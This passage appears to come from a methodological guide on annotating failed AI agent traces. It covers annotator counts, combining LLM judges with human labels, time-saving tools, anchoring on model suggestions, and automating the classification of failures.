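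Assigning more annotators to each trace is worthwhile if they have to find every faulty step. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, three experts labelled every trace, and 56% of the steps marked as failures were marked by only one expert. With a single annotator per trace, the list of faulty steps would depend heavily on who that annotator was.

When a team compares two agents on a category that makes up about 20% of each agent's failures, having people label 120 traces per agent measures the difference to within 10 points. Adding a judge with a kappa of 0.77 narrows the margin to 7.5 points, even though people label only 90 traces per agent. With a kappa of 0.51, the margin is again 10 points, so the team would have paid for the judge and gained no precision. In both cases, people need to label traces from both agents, because the judge may make different errors on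 each.

Six hours is very little time for discussion and rechecking, so the comparison plans work best for a team with a stable codebook. Such a team could also use some of the 40 codebook traces for the comparison.

### Ways to save reading time

The evaluation may already show annotators where to start looking for the cause of a failure. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) labels the steps that contributed to failures in tool-use tasks. Its annotators used the evaluation's verdicts on individual claims in each result. An annotator who knows which claim is wrong can trace it back to the step that produced it. This works less well for omissions, which leave no wrong claim to trace.

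A better viewer should help too. Husain and Shankar offer software that builds an annotation interface for a team's own traces, but they don't report how much time it saves. If about 9 minutes of the time spent on each trace is fixed, the most useful feature may be a screen that shows the task, the expected result and the test output together. Hiding repeated text would help reduce the remaining time.

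Summaries could save more time, but as with Potts and Sudhof's signal reports, annotators can't see what has been left out. A summary is safer as an index, with each sentence linked to the step it describes.

Annotators can decide faster when the questions are simpler. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, timed people checking photographs for pedestrians left unlabelled in an existing dataset. Eleven yes-or-no answers about one marked object took 38 seconds in total, while drawing a box around an object took 44. When they split the question into whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing, 22 answers took 57 seconds in total and gave a more precise result, partly because there were twice as many answers.

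That speed won't carry over directly to agent traces. A person can see a marked object at a glance, but someone deciding whether an agent skipped a check may have to search 40 steps. Yes-or-no questions save the most time when a program can supply the relevant passage, such as everything after the last code edit.

Annotators who look only at the passages a model flags in a trace will miss any errors the model doesn't flag. Penquitt and colleagues had people review only the objects that software proposed as possible errors, and this missed up to 66% of the errors in the dataset.

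### Model suggestions and anchoring

Long traces take a lot of time to annotate, which makes it tempting to start from a model's suggestions. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of failures by search agents, the average failed trace has 73 messages and 65,100 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 first proposed passages where the error might be, with a reason and a category for each. One of four annotators then checked the proposals and could move, relabel or reject them. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), which also labels decisive errors in long traces, showed annotators suggestions from three models.

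Annotators who see a model's suggestion first may anchor on it and stay close to that answer. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured speed and anchoring in an experiment with 410 online workers, who used a codebook of themes to label short excerpts from community conversations. In the main test, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts about COVID-19 and vaccination, with or without suggestions from GPT-4.

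| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five workers chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's score against the workers' labels (F1) | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Excerpts labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

Workers who saw the suggestions took longer, partly because they also had to answer a question about whether the suggestions were helpful. They felt more confident but did no better on questions that tested whether they understood the task. Telling them that the suggestions came from AI made little difference.

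The last row of the table shows how anchoring can distort a count. One of the rarest themes became almost five times as common, even though people made the final decision on every label.

Model suggestions could work better or worse for agent failures than they did for this task. The excerpts averaged about 600 characters, so suggestions could save little reading. In a long trace, a model that points to the right step might save a lot of time. The themes were also subjective, and unaided workers often disagreed about them, so suggestions could sway workers more than they would for a category that requires proof from the trace. Experts may resist suggestions better than online workers do. A team can measure the time saved by having annotators label 20 traces with suggestions and 20 similar ones without, which takes about 15 hours.

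Anchoring does the most harm when the team uses the resulting labels to test a judge. Schroeder and colleagues saw GPT-4's score rise from 0.47 to 0.79 although its labels had not changed. Anchoring also weakens the correction of a judge's counts. In the earlier example of a prediction-powered estimate, unaided people applied a category to 26 of 200 sampled traces and the judge applied it to 18, which gave an estimate of 14% for the pool. If people who saw the judge's labels dropped half of their disagreements with it, they would report 22 cases, and the estimate would fall to 12%.

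As a precaution, *SearchAuditor* drew the suggestions from a model it was not going to test. This helps, but different models can apply the codebook in similar ways that differ from how people apply it. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, Llama 3.1 scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels but only 0.44 against those of unaided people. Labels anchored on GPT-4's suggestions would therefore probably inflate Llama's score as well.

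*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labelling what texts reveal about their speakers, uses a stronger safeguard by showing annotators the model's answer only after they have given their own. The model's answers still helped annotators catch things they had missed, such as the relevance of "This doesn't look vegetarian!" to the label "vegetarian". This order loses most of the time that model suggestions would save, because annotators have to read everything first. A team without the budget to do this for every trace can do it for the random sample it uses for its estimates and allow earlier suggestions for the other traces.

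Husain and Shankar also advise reading the first 30 traces unaided because of anchoring. They warn that early suggestions can hide failures that annotators would recognise from knowing the product or what its users need. An experiment by Choi and colleagues (2024), which Schroeder and colleagues describe, supports this advice. Analysts who saw a model's list of topics for a set of texts produced different lists from analysts who had not seen it. In open coding, that influence would affect which categories annotators create, and counting failures later can't reveal a missing category.

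Annotating 30 traces without model suggestions takes 11 hours at 22 minutes each. The team can then compare its notes with the model's suggestions, but the suggestions can still influence the labels that people assign after they start seeing them.

### When categorising by hand is not worth it

Reading runs that a program can classify wastes annotators' time. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* removed runs that failed purely because of an infrastructure error before labelling began, since the step at fault was obvious. A team can label such runs automatically and still include them in its totals.

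If 500 of the 5,000 failures contain the same failed action three times in a row, reading those 500 would take 183 hours, while a program could find them in minutes once someone had written it. People should still read perhaps 20 of the matches, which would take 7 hours, because a rule can correctly match a pattern that isn't a mistake. For example, an agent that checks three times whether a slow job has finished may be doing the right thing.

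Some judgements need a person only once per task. *MAADBench* describes a dataset by Pathak and colleagues (2025) that needed an expert to define the expected course of action for each of 637 prompts. Software could then check 5,169 traces, about eight per prompt, for departures from it. The method suits tasks with one correct route, but it could flag an unusual solution as an error when several routes are valid.

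*MAADBench* generates puzzles along with their answers, so labelling a new trace costs almost nothing. These labels show which step was wrong, but a team would still have to work out why.

A team can easily choose a time-consuming method, as the unchecked refunds in the invented pool show. Husain and Shankar's guideline for testing a judge is at least 60 true cases across the development and test sets. The pool contains exactly 60 unchecked refunds, so the team would have to read all 200 customer-service failures to find them. That would take 73 hours, and the team would then have no cases left for the judge to find. A program could instead search the logs for refunds that the agent granted without first opening the policy.

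Categories are also unnecessary when there are few failures or one obvious cause. A team with 15 failures can read and discuss them all in under six hours. If 20 of the first 30 traces share an easily fixed fault, the team should fix it and rerun the tasks before using the other 109 hours of its budget, because the remaining failures may look different.
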